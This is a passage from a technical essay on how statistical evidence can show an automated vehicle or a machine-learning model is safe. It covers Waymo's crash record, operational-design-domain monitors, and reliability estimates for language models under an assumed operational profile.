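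A condition with plentiful records is not necessarily safe either. The method will include a dangerous condition if aircraft often fly in it and nobody has marked it as outside. Christensen and colleagues therefore present their boundary as a supplement to expert knowledge and leave the proof of safety within it to other methods. People must also choose what to measure. If the park shuttle's records contained only rain, light and speed, the kernel method could draw a very accurate boundary in those three dimensions and still fail to account for the mural.

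## Showing that an automated vehicle is safe inside its domain

Even if a vehicle never leaves its operational design domain (ODD), its crash rate depends on how often it meets each condition within that domain.

### Counting miles without a death

Vehicles drive continuously, so assessors usually measure failures per mile. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Treating each mile as one demand, the formula for failure-free tests gives, for 95% confidence,

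**n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.**

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover this distance, and would have to do so without a single death. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so testing for them takes less driving. To show that it matches the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury. To show that it matches the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, it would have to drive 1.6 million miles without a crash.

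Showing that a vehicle is slightly safer than human drivers takes much more driving. If its true death rate were 20% below the human rate, testers would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing a difference with 95% confidence. If it were 5% below, they would need 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock used the national death rate because they were considering vehicles that could drive anywhere. They note that vehicles with a limited domain need a different benchmark, which can make safety harder to show. If human drivers on a city's slow streets had only 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, a vehicle confined to those streets would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show it was as safe as they are.

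The mix of driving conditions also matters. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to a member of a safety engineers' mailing list, Thomas (2016) wrote that the RAND figures hold only if the cars drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers. Suppose a vehicle drives 275 million miles without a death, 1% of them in rain, and then moves to a region where 10% of its miles are in rain. Rain was always inside its ODD, but the tests included only 2.75 million rainy miles, so by Bishop and Povyakalo's formula the worst-case bound rises to 10.9 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate.

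### Adding what engineers already know

Assessors can reduce the mileage if they have other reasons to trust the vehicle. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied conservative Bayesian inference, Bishop and colleagues' worst-case method, to automated vehicles. The assessor starts with a confidence *θ* that the vehicle meets an engineering goal, a death rate no higher than *ε*. The worst case puts the remaining belief at a rate barely above the one the assessor wants to rule out, *p*. The number of miles without a death needed for 95% confidence is then

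**n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε),**

where 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. In their example *p* is the human death rate and *ε* is a hundredth of it.

| Confidence in the goal before road tests | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| None stated (Kalra and Paddock) | 275 million |

The 69 million miles raise the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 95%, so most of that confidence has to come from something other than driving. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety subsystems that stop the vehicle without machine learning, since engineers can verify these by conventional methods. If the assessor holds only these beliefs, no amount of driving can support a claim that the vehicle is safer than the goal requires.

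By the same method, a single death would raise the mileage needed by the assessor with 90% prior confidence from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. The increase is this large because the worst case allows that a vehicle meeting the goal might be so safe that it almost never has a fatal crash. A death is then strong evidence that this vehicle does not meet the goal.

Zhao and colleagues also considered a vehicle that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and is about to move to another. If the assessor is certain that it will be no less safe there, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The 170 million exceeds the first city's 69 million because the prior confidence in the engineering goal applied only to the first city. The same calculation covers a software update,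 with the old and new versions in place of the two cities.

For less demanding targets, testers can easily drive the distances the method requires. A farm vehicle in a restricted area might need a failure rate below one per 1,000 miles, with a goal of one per 10,000. With 90% prior confidence that the vehicle meets that goal, under 1,000 failure-free miles would be enough.

### Testing by scenario

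Most miles of ordinary driving are uneventful, so scenario-based testing concentrates on short sequences of events that could lead to a crash. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* describes one from January 2026, when a child ran into the street from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. A driverless taxi struck the child, who had minor injuries.

Testers derive such scenarios from the ODD by combining its roads, weather and other road users with the manoeuvres the vehicle has to perform. If the domain includes parked cars and pedestrians, they need a scenario in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car. They then turn the scenario into variables, such as the taxi's speed, the wetness of the road and the distance at which the pedestrian comes into view, and choose a range for each. A test case fixes one value for every variable.

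Testers next choose how many combinations to cover. Ten attributes with five values each have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. At one minute each, a single simulator would need more than 18 years to run them all. Covering every pair of values requires far fewer tests. The ten attributes form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125 pairs of values. Each test covers 45 of these, one for each pair of attributes, and a suitably chosen set of 45 tests can cover them all.

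This saving assumes that two conditions are enough to cause any failure. Any three attributes have 125 combinations of values, and 45 tests can cover at most 36% of them. A vehicle that misses pedestrians only on a wet road, in low sun and beside a parked van could therefore easily pass. Reducing each attribute to five values can also hide a failure that occurs only between two of those values.

Passing a set of scenarios does not show how often the vehicle will crash. For that, testers have to weight each scenario by exposure, meaning how often the vehicle will encounter it. The numbers in this example are invented:

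| Scenario | Encounters per million miles | Crashes per encounter | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes sharply | 2,000 | 0.00001 | 0.02 |
| Another car runs a red light | 50 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle | 20 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | | | **0.32** |

If pedestrians in another city step out five times as often, the total rises to 1.12 crashes per million miles, even though the ODD, the software and the scenario results are unchanged. Testers therefore need a new exposure estimate for each city, but getting one takes much less driving than waiting for crashes. In a million miles they would see about 20 pedestrians step out, but an average of only 0.2 crashes with them. The total still leaves out scenarios that nobody thought to include.

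Testers usually estimate crashes per encounter in simulation, where they can repeat a dangerous event thousands of times. By 2020 the driverless taxi company Waymo had simulated more than ten billion miles and driven about 20 million, according to Zhao and colleagues. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its software for each driver in turn. The simulated vehicle avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. Replacing the other driver is the harder test, because a careful driver in the first position can avoid starting the conflict simply by not making the original mistake.

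Such results depend on the simulator's accuracy. Suppose a taxi travels at 25 miles per hour and starts to brake half a second after a pedestrian appears. If the simulator assumes that the taxi slows by 8 metres per second every second, it stops in 13.4 metres. If the real street is wet and the taxi can slow by only 5 metres per second every second, it needs 18.1 metres. For a pedestrian who appears between 13.4 and 18.1 metres ahead, the simulated taxi would stop in time but the real one would not. Running more simulations with the same braking assumption would not correct this error.

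Testers can look for such errors by repeating some simulated cases on a test track with a dummy pedestrian, or by feeding recorded encounters into the simulator and comparing the results. The number of comparisons limits what they can conclude. If the simulator predicted the outcome correctly in all of 100 track tests, they could say with 95% confidence only that it is wrong less than about 3% of the time. That limit is three times the 1% crash probability that the example relies on for pedestrians.

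### The record of a driverless fleet

Once vehicles are carrying passengers, assessors can count actual crashes. The largest published comparison comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each part by the share of its own miles driven there. It also raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

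| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are Poisson intervals, the standard choice for counts of rare events. They treat the human benchmark rates as exactly known, so they account for chance but not for errors in those rates.

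The reduction varies by type of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, covered the first 56.7 million miles. It found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (95% interval 87% to 99%), as quoted by ScienceBlog. In the data to June 2026, the reduction for rear-end injury crashes is only 48%. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's crash rate therefore also depends on how other people drive, which may differ in the next city.

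| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, human | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Serious crashes, expected at human rate | Serious crashes, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 0.56 | 10 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 0.67 | 33 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 0.86 | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 0.52 | 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 0.81 | 2 | 0 |

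The injury rate for human driving in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco rate is 90% below the human rate in that city, but only 66% below the human rate in Phoenix. A single national benchmark would not show this difference between cities.

Waymo's record of no serious crashes in Atlanta is weak evidence that its vehicles are safer than human drivers. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), based on slightly earlier data, reports Waymo's estimate that a typical driver would have had roughly 1.2 such crashes over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of having none. Over the distance driven by the end of June, the chance is still about 15%. The evidence on less serious injuries is much stronger, because Waymo had about seven injury crashes in Atlanta and human drivers would have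 had about 56.

An independent study also found fewer crashes, though by a smaller margin. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

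The researchers needed an oracle to decide which incidents a human driver would have reported to the police. Across all companies, there were 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, and they judged only 22% of these serious enough. A stricter or looser judgement would change the 68%. Comparing insurance claims avoids this step. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among all drivers, and 90% fewer than among drivers of the newest cars.

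Other American operators do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates the same way. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers all the companies that report crashes to the federal government, but can only compare the mix of crash types.

Together these studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets in the areas studied. They are much weaker evidence about other conditions. Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, and none of its five areas has much snow. Waymo also combines miles from many hardware and software versions, so the average crash rate may not match that of the newest version.

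Waymo does not report deaths separately from serious injuries, and acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, human drivers would have about three deaths in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that mileage would be just short of the 275 million miles needed to claim, with 95% confidence, that the fleet matches the national rate. That rate is also the wrong benchmark for city taxis, because it includes freeways, rural roads and motorcycles.

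### What an approval certifies

Regulators have to decide whether to approve a vehicle before it has such a record. European Union Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer describes the ODD, and the authority audits the manufacturer's safety documents and tests the vehicle on a track and on public roads. The regulation also lists traffic scenarios to consider and sets rules for judging whether a simulator is credible. After approval, the manufacturer has to report how the vehicle performs in service.

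The regulation gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for accepting a vehicle. Demonstrating this from driving data alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour. Approval therefore means that the authority accepted the manufacturer's evidence for the declared domain, not that anyone has measured the death rate.

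The United Nations forum for vehicle rules has been preparing a worldwide regulation on automated driving systems. Its drafts take a similar approach, combining an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests, monitoring of vehicles in service, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for authorised vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the act fully in the second half of 2027. A comparison with average drivers, like Waymo's, cannot show that a vehicle meets this standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo says a benchmark of unimpaired drivers would be valuable but is hard to construct,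 because nobody records how many miles they drive.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags. Federal regulators do not traditionally approve a vehicle's driving ability before it goes on the road, though some states require permits. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency, collects crash reports and investigates possible defects. After the crash in Santa Monica, it opened an investigation to examine whether the taxi had obeyed the speed limit and been cautious enough near a school. But IIHS points out that companies must report crashes but not mileage, so the agency cannot calculate from these reports how often a company's vehicles crash per mile.

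## Detecting and handling exits from the domain

A safety record or an approval for one operational design domain (ODD) applies only while the vehicle stays inside it. Some limits of an ODD are physically impossible to cross. For example, a shuttle on rails cannot leave its route. For the other limits, the vehicle needs a safe way to stop and a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the vehicle is still inside its ODD.

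### From a sensor reading to a safe stop

The ODD of the park shuttle allows up to 2.5 mm of rain per hour, averaged over ten minutes. The monitor compares the average from a rain gauge with this limit. If rain of 20 mm per hour suddenly begins, the average takes 75 seconds to reach 2.5 mm per hour. At its wet-weather speed of 8 km/h, the shuttle travels 167 metres in that time. Averaging keeps the shuttle from stopping for every brief shower, but it also delays the stop when a storm begins.

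Because stopping takes time, the monitor should also predict exits. If the average is rising by 0.5 mm per hour every minute, and the shuttle needs three minutes to reach a lay-by, it has to set off when the average reaches 1.0 mm per hour. Before that, it can restrict its operation, for instance by slowing down.

A vehicle that cannot hand over to a person has to reach a minimal risk condition, a safe state such as a controlled stop. It gets there by performing a minimal risk manoeuvre. According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), Lee and colleagues showed in 2024 that the timing of this manoeuvre and the way the vehicle stops affect safety after a fault. For example, a car that stops in a fast lane may be in more danger than one that drives slowly to the next exit.

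A safety case has to cover the whole sequence from recognising the conditions to responding to an exit. For automated trucks that drive between freight hubs, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) splits the argument into three claims: the truck classifies the conditions correctly, it declares an exit when the conditions are outside the ODD, and this declaration leads to a minimal risk manoeuvre. Engineers can keep checking the first claim in service, for example by tracking how often the trucks fail to detect snow.

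### The remaining risk and the cost of false alarms

The risk from exits that the monitor misses is

**exit risk = u × m × f,**

where *u* is the share of demands outside the domain, *m* is the share of these that the monitor misses, and *f* is the probability that the system fails on a missed one. Suppose 1% of the shuttle's trips run into fog, the monitor misses 5% of these, and the shuttle fails on 20% of foggy trips. The exit risk is then 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 trips.

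This multiplication is correct only if the shuttle fails as often in the fog that the monitor misses as in other fog. Suppose instead that half the foggy trips meet patchy fog. On those trips, the monitor misses the fog 10% of the time and the shuttle fails 40% of the time, while on the other foggy trips neither goes wrong. The averages are still 5% and 20%, but the exit risk doubles to 0.0002. Assessors who know nothing about *f* have to set it to 1, which gives 0.0005.

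They also need evidence for *m*. Showing with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 5% of exits takes 59 exits without a miss. If the shuttle meets fog on only one trip in 100, it would need about 5,900 trips to encounter that many exits.

A more sensitive monitor misses fewer exits but raises more false alarms, and every unnecessary stop carries some risk, such as a rear-end collision. The table shows the expected number of failures in 10,000 trips, assuming that 100 trips run into fog and 1% of all stops end in a failure. It excludes ordinary failures inside the domain.

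| Monitor | Failures after missed exits | Stops (false alarms) | Failures after stops | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Misses 5% of exits, false alarm on 2% of other trips | 1 | 293 (198) | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Misses 1% of exits, false alarm on 10% of other trips | 0.2 | 1,089 (990) | 10.9 | 11.1 |

The monitor that misses fewer exits is worse overall. Even with the better monitor, about two thirds of the stops are false alarms, because most trips never meet fog. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore scores monitors on both how much safety they add and how much they reduce availability. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which describes BMW's approach, treats frequent minimal risk manoeuvres as a safety matter in themselves and gives the example of a team that examines every such manoeuvre in the fleet.

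### Conditions that a monitor can measure

A monitor is easiest to trust when it can measure a condition without interpreting a scene. A vehicle can get its speed from its wheels, its position from satellites and the rainfall from a gauge. But detecting roadworks, a police officer's signal or a pedestrian behind a van requires the same kind of perception that the monitor is supposed to check.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make a similar distinction between two kinds of guard, their word for a component that checks a system and can override it. Conventional software can keep a drone inside a fixed block of airspace, even if the AI flying it is unpredictable. But a guard that checks a car's planned path against the car's own map of nearby objects will approve a path through a pedestrian the cameras missed. Bloomfield and Rushby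 suggest that designers could sometimes make guarding easier by changing the task, for instance by giving a shuttle bus its own track.

The German Aerospace Center tested an ODD with measured limits in flight, as Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) report in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. A six-rotor drone stood in for an air taxi that must not land while anyone is on the landing pad, and a neural network looked for people in images from a downward-facing camera. The researchers used the available training data and their own judgement to set the network's ODD: 20 to 50 metres above the ground, a speed of at most 10 metres per second, a camera tilt of at most 10 degrees, and a marked area of the airfield.

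They made 12 flights in October 2022, all but the first over mannequins, and deliberately broke the limits on some of them. They labelled 587 of the 6,993 images by hand. Precision is the share of the network's detections that were correct, and recall is the share of the mannequins it found.

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Inside the ODD only | 0.96 | 0.87 |

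Simple measurements of height, speed and angle thus removed most of the errors. The gain depends on how many images the researchers took outside the limits, so it would differ in ordinary service. Even inside the ODD, the network missed 13% of the mannequins, which is far too many for a system that alone decides whether to land. The monitor was also not connected to the autopilot, so the flights tested detection but not the response.

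For the last flight, the researchers covered the lens with three layers of clear tape to imitate a fault that none of these limits would catch. A second monitor measured four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (a stand-in for contrast) and the amount of sharp edges. The first three were much the same with and without the tape, so a monitor that measured only those would have missed the blur. The amount of sharp edges completely separated the images taken with tape from those taken without it. Hartmann, Rüter and Jünger (2025), in *Ensuring Safety of Deep Learning Components Using Improved Image-Level Property Selection*, confirm that it is unclear which image properties to monitor and propose a procedure for choosing them.

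### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A more general approach is out-of-distribution detection, which is meant to recognise inputs that come from a different distribution from the training data. In principle it could catch conditions that nobody thought to list, such as smoke from a barbecue.

However, the training data and the ODD have different boundaries, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates with a diagram. If the shuttle's developers trained it only in dry weather, light rain is unfamiliar even though the ODD allows it. Fog, which the ODD forbids, may look familiar if the training data included some foggy pictures. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adds that engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain.

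Many detectors use the trained model itself. Some flag an input when the model is unsure how to classify it, and others when the model's internal representation of it lies far from those of the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither method measures whether an input is out of distribution. A classifier of cats and dogs may be unsure about a blurry photo of an ordinary cat but sure that a fox is a dog. Li and colleagues find that this mismatch causes errors that larger models and more data do not remove.

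Detection also has mathematical limits. Researchers call it learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no algorithm can do this if the pairs are unrestricted. One reason is that the two distributions can overlap. Black ice can look exactly like a wet road in a photograph, so a detector given only the photograph has to be wrong about one of them.

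Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that this holds even if the number of examples needed is allowed to vary from case to case. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many pairs of distributions, and these pairs differ in which other inputs count as familiar.

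The problem becomes solvable if every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance from every familiar one. A detector can then safely accept any input within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. With more examples, it wrongly rejects fewer familiar inputs. But many ODD limits have no such gap. The shuttle's domain, for example, includes rain at 2.4 mm per hour but not at 2.6 mm. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable without a gap if the two kinds of input do not overlap and the probability density of either kind varies smoothly enough.

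They suggest that detectors may do reasonably well in practice because real data and standard benchmarks have such properties. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. A miss rate measured on one set of unfamiliar inputs therefore need not hold for another. To know *m* in the exit-risk formula, assessors would need a profile of the exits that will occur in service, which is even harder to get than a profile of normal use.

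### Guards and micro-ODDs

Bloomfield and Rushby argue for runtime verification because nobody understands a large neural network well enough to show in advance that it is safe in all circumstances. A guard only has to check that the system's actions are safe in the circumstances the system encounters. If the guard is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods, the safety argument can rest mainly on the guard.

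Automatic emergency braking is the obvious guard for a car, but it covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a study of 5.9 million accidents, sorted into 37 categories, and tests in which existing braking systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. They also give the counterargument that a guard acting at the last second does not need to identify the cause of the danger, because it can only brake or swerve.

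Emergency braking is also abrupt. A car's AI might recognize a cardboard box and decide to drive over it, while a simple guard detects an obstacle and brakes hard. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore add an intermediate system that also uses AI and acts earlier, perhaps by changing lanes. They compare it to the limitation system in a nuclear plant, which is designed to keep the reactor within safe limits so that the emergency shutdown rarely has to act. The intermediate system does not need to be very reliable, because it only has to make hard braking rare enough to tolerate.

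They also propose using several simple guards, each for a narrow set of conditions that they call a micro-ODD. In dense traffic, the guard might combine forward-looking radar with emergency braking. On an open highway, it might slow the car and use cameras without AI to look further ahead. A detector recognises the current micro-ODD and selects the matching guard. Engineers choose the micro-ODDs to suit what each guard can reliably do, so they don't have to match the categories in an ODD taxonomy.

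Safety then depends heavily on the detector. Suppose each guard misses one hazard in 1,000 in its own micro-ODD but half of them elsewhere. If the detector picks the wrong guard 1% of the time, the overall miss rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.006, six times that of a correctly chosen guard. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's task is rather simple and might not need AI. That seems plausible for telling dense traffic from an open road, but less so for noticing that workers have just closed a lane. They present micro-ODDs as a design idea, without test results.

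### Three failures on the road

Waymo's driverless taxis have faced several conditions at or beyond the limit of what they could handle. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that it also knocked out mobile phone networks. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Stanford CIS that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests had created a backlog and delayed some responses. Cars stopped in traffic, and some blocked one another. Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, according to Smart Cities Dive.

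The cars recognised the dark traffic signals, but their response failed because it relied on workers who could not help the whole fleet at once. Suppose 500 cars each make one request every ten hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. On average, fewer than one worker is busy, but if a power failure makes every car send a request every ten minutes, 50 are. Stopping may be a minimal risk condition for one car, but Axios points out that hundreds of stationary cars could block a street in an earthquake or fire.

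The response failed differently in San Antonio, Texas, on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* explains that the software recognised the hazard and slowed the car, but still let it drive into the water, which swept it away. The monitor detected the exit, so the exit-risk formula leaves out this kind of failure. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, until it had a permanent fix, tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that a Waymo blocked a street in Austin in early May, apparently because of water that human drivers in the next lane crossed without trouble.

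Detection failed in Waymo's driverless freeway service, which began in California in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. Waymo paused freeway service, recalled its fleet in June and resumed in July, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* recounts. But on 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. Whether or not the ODD included construction zones, the cars had to recognise them, either to drive through them safely or to stay out.

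Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and had not stayed stopped for police hand signals. On 11 November, before the recall, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. The ban replaces a limit that depends on perception with one that a car can enforce from its position on a map, but it also prevents every freeway trip that would have been safe.

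## Reliability estimates for machine-learning models under an assumed profile

A language model receives requests in plain text rather than measurements such as a park shuttle's readings of rain and speed, and assessors rarely know how often each kind of request will arrive. Most researchers who estimate the reliability of machine-learning models therefore assume a profile and base their estimates on it.

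### From cells to kinds of task

The method began with image classifiers. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), Zhao, Huang and colleagues divide the possible inputs into cells so small that everything in a cell should have the same correct label. For each cell, they estimate the probability that the next input falls in it and the share of the cell's inputs that the classifier gets wrong. They multiply the two and add up the products for all cells to get the probability of an error on the next input.

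In the simplest example, the inputs are points in a square divided into 250 × 250 cells. The average error rate across cells is 0.30%, but weighting each cell by how often inputs fall in it raises the rate to 0.49%, because many inputs lie near the boundary between two classes, where errors are most common.

Images have too many dimensions to divide into cells this way. Dividing each dimension into 250 parts gives 62,500 cells in two dimensions but about 15 billion billion in eight. Zhao and colleagues therefore compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers and examine only the most-used cells. They also assume that their data represent actual use. In cells without data, they take the classifier's most common answer as the correct label, so a cell where the classifier is usually wrong could look reliable.

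For language models, assessors can use kinds of task instead of cells. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called HIP-LLM. The paper defines a model's reliability as the probability that it completes a stated number of future tasks without failure under a given operational profile. A task may take several prompts, but each task starts in a new session so that earlier tasks cannot affect it.

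HIP-LLM sorts tasks into domains, such as coding and law, and divides these into subdomains, such as Python and C++. It treats domains as independent, but lets results in one subdomain inform the estimates for others in the same domain. Suppose that the typical success rate in a domain is *μ*, and that this knowledge is worth as much as *ν* tests. If the model succeeds on *C* of *N* tests in one subdomain, its estimated success rate there is

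**(C + μν) / (N + ν).**

With *μ* at 85% and *ν* at 50, six successes in ten tests give an estimate of 81%, while 600 in 1,000 give 61%. The fewer tests a subdomain has, the more its estimate depends on results from the other subdomains rather than its own. HIP-LLM treats *μ* and *ν* as uncertain and updates the assessor's beliefs about them using all the results in the domain.

The assessor then weights each subdomain by its share of use. If subdomain *j* makes up a share *w*ⱼ of all tasks and the model succeeds there with probability *θ*ⱼ,

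**P(no failure in N tasks) = (w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …)^N.**

### Sets of priors

The result also depends on the assessor's beliefs before the test (the prior). As in conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor may be unable to justify one exact prior, so HIP-LLM accepts a range of priors, repeats the calculation for many of them and reports an envelope from the lowest result to the highest.

Suppose, in a simplified case with one kind of task, that the assessor expects a success rate between 80% and 90% and gives this belief the weight of 100 tests. After 17 successes in 20 tests, the estimates range from 81% to 89%. After 1,700 successes in 2,000 tests, they range from 84.8% to 85.2%, so the choice of prior hardly matters. Even under a single prior, a finite sample leaves some uncertainty, which HIP-LLM includes by calculating a probability distribution for each prior instead of a single estimate.

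### Two reading tests

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried the method on four models, using two sets of programming tasks and two reading tests. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. Taking these scores as exact success rates, the formula gives:

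| Mix of tasks | GPT-4o, one task | GPT-4o, ten in a row | Sonnet 4.5, one task | Sonnet 4.5, ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% BoolQ, 20% RACE-H | 84% | 17% | 89% | 30% |
| 20% BoolQ, 80% RACE-H | 62% | 1% | 85% | 20% |

The change in task mix makes GPT-4o about 19 times less likely to complete ten tasks in a row, but reduces Sonnet's chance by only a third. As with the accounting program, the profile matters most when a system is much better at some tasks than at others.

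In these illustrative mixes, the paper sets the share of RACE-H at 10%, 51.7% and 90%, and none of these figures comes from records of use. Its results for GPT-4o are also inconsistent. The table of scores puts GPT-4o last of the four models on RACE-H, almost 27 percentage points behind the next worst, but the discussion of the same test ranks it second.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also ran simulations with a known success rate of 58.6%. They compared HIP-LLM with three other Bayesian methods, using the true profile, a slightly wrong one and one based on the sizes of the datasets. Every method came within about 1.6 percentage points of the true rate with every profile. With large samples, the simplest method was slightly closer with the dataset profile than with the true one. The wrong profiles evidently changed the weighted average very little, so the simulations do not show how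 large an error a badly wrong profile could cause in an assessor's estimate.

### When several models vote

A developer who finds one model too unreliable might run three and take a majority vote. *More Agents, More Reliable?*, a November 2026 preprint by Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, extends HIP-LLM to such systems. It studies a program that reads European Chemicals Agency web pages and lists a substance's official hazard statements.

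Tunctürk and colleagues gave saved pages for nine substances, including acetone and nicotine, to each of three models ten times. They excluded three of the 270 calls because of server errors. An answer was correct only if it matched the agency's list exactly. Two of the substances have one hazard statement and the other seven have several. The researchers assumed that substances with several statements would make up 80% of demands.

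| System | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Envelope for the PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | | | 3.6–6.2% |
| Vote, observed | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% |

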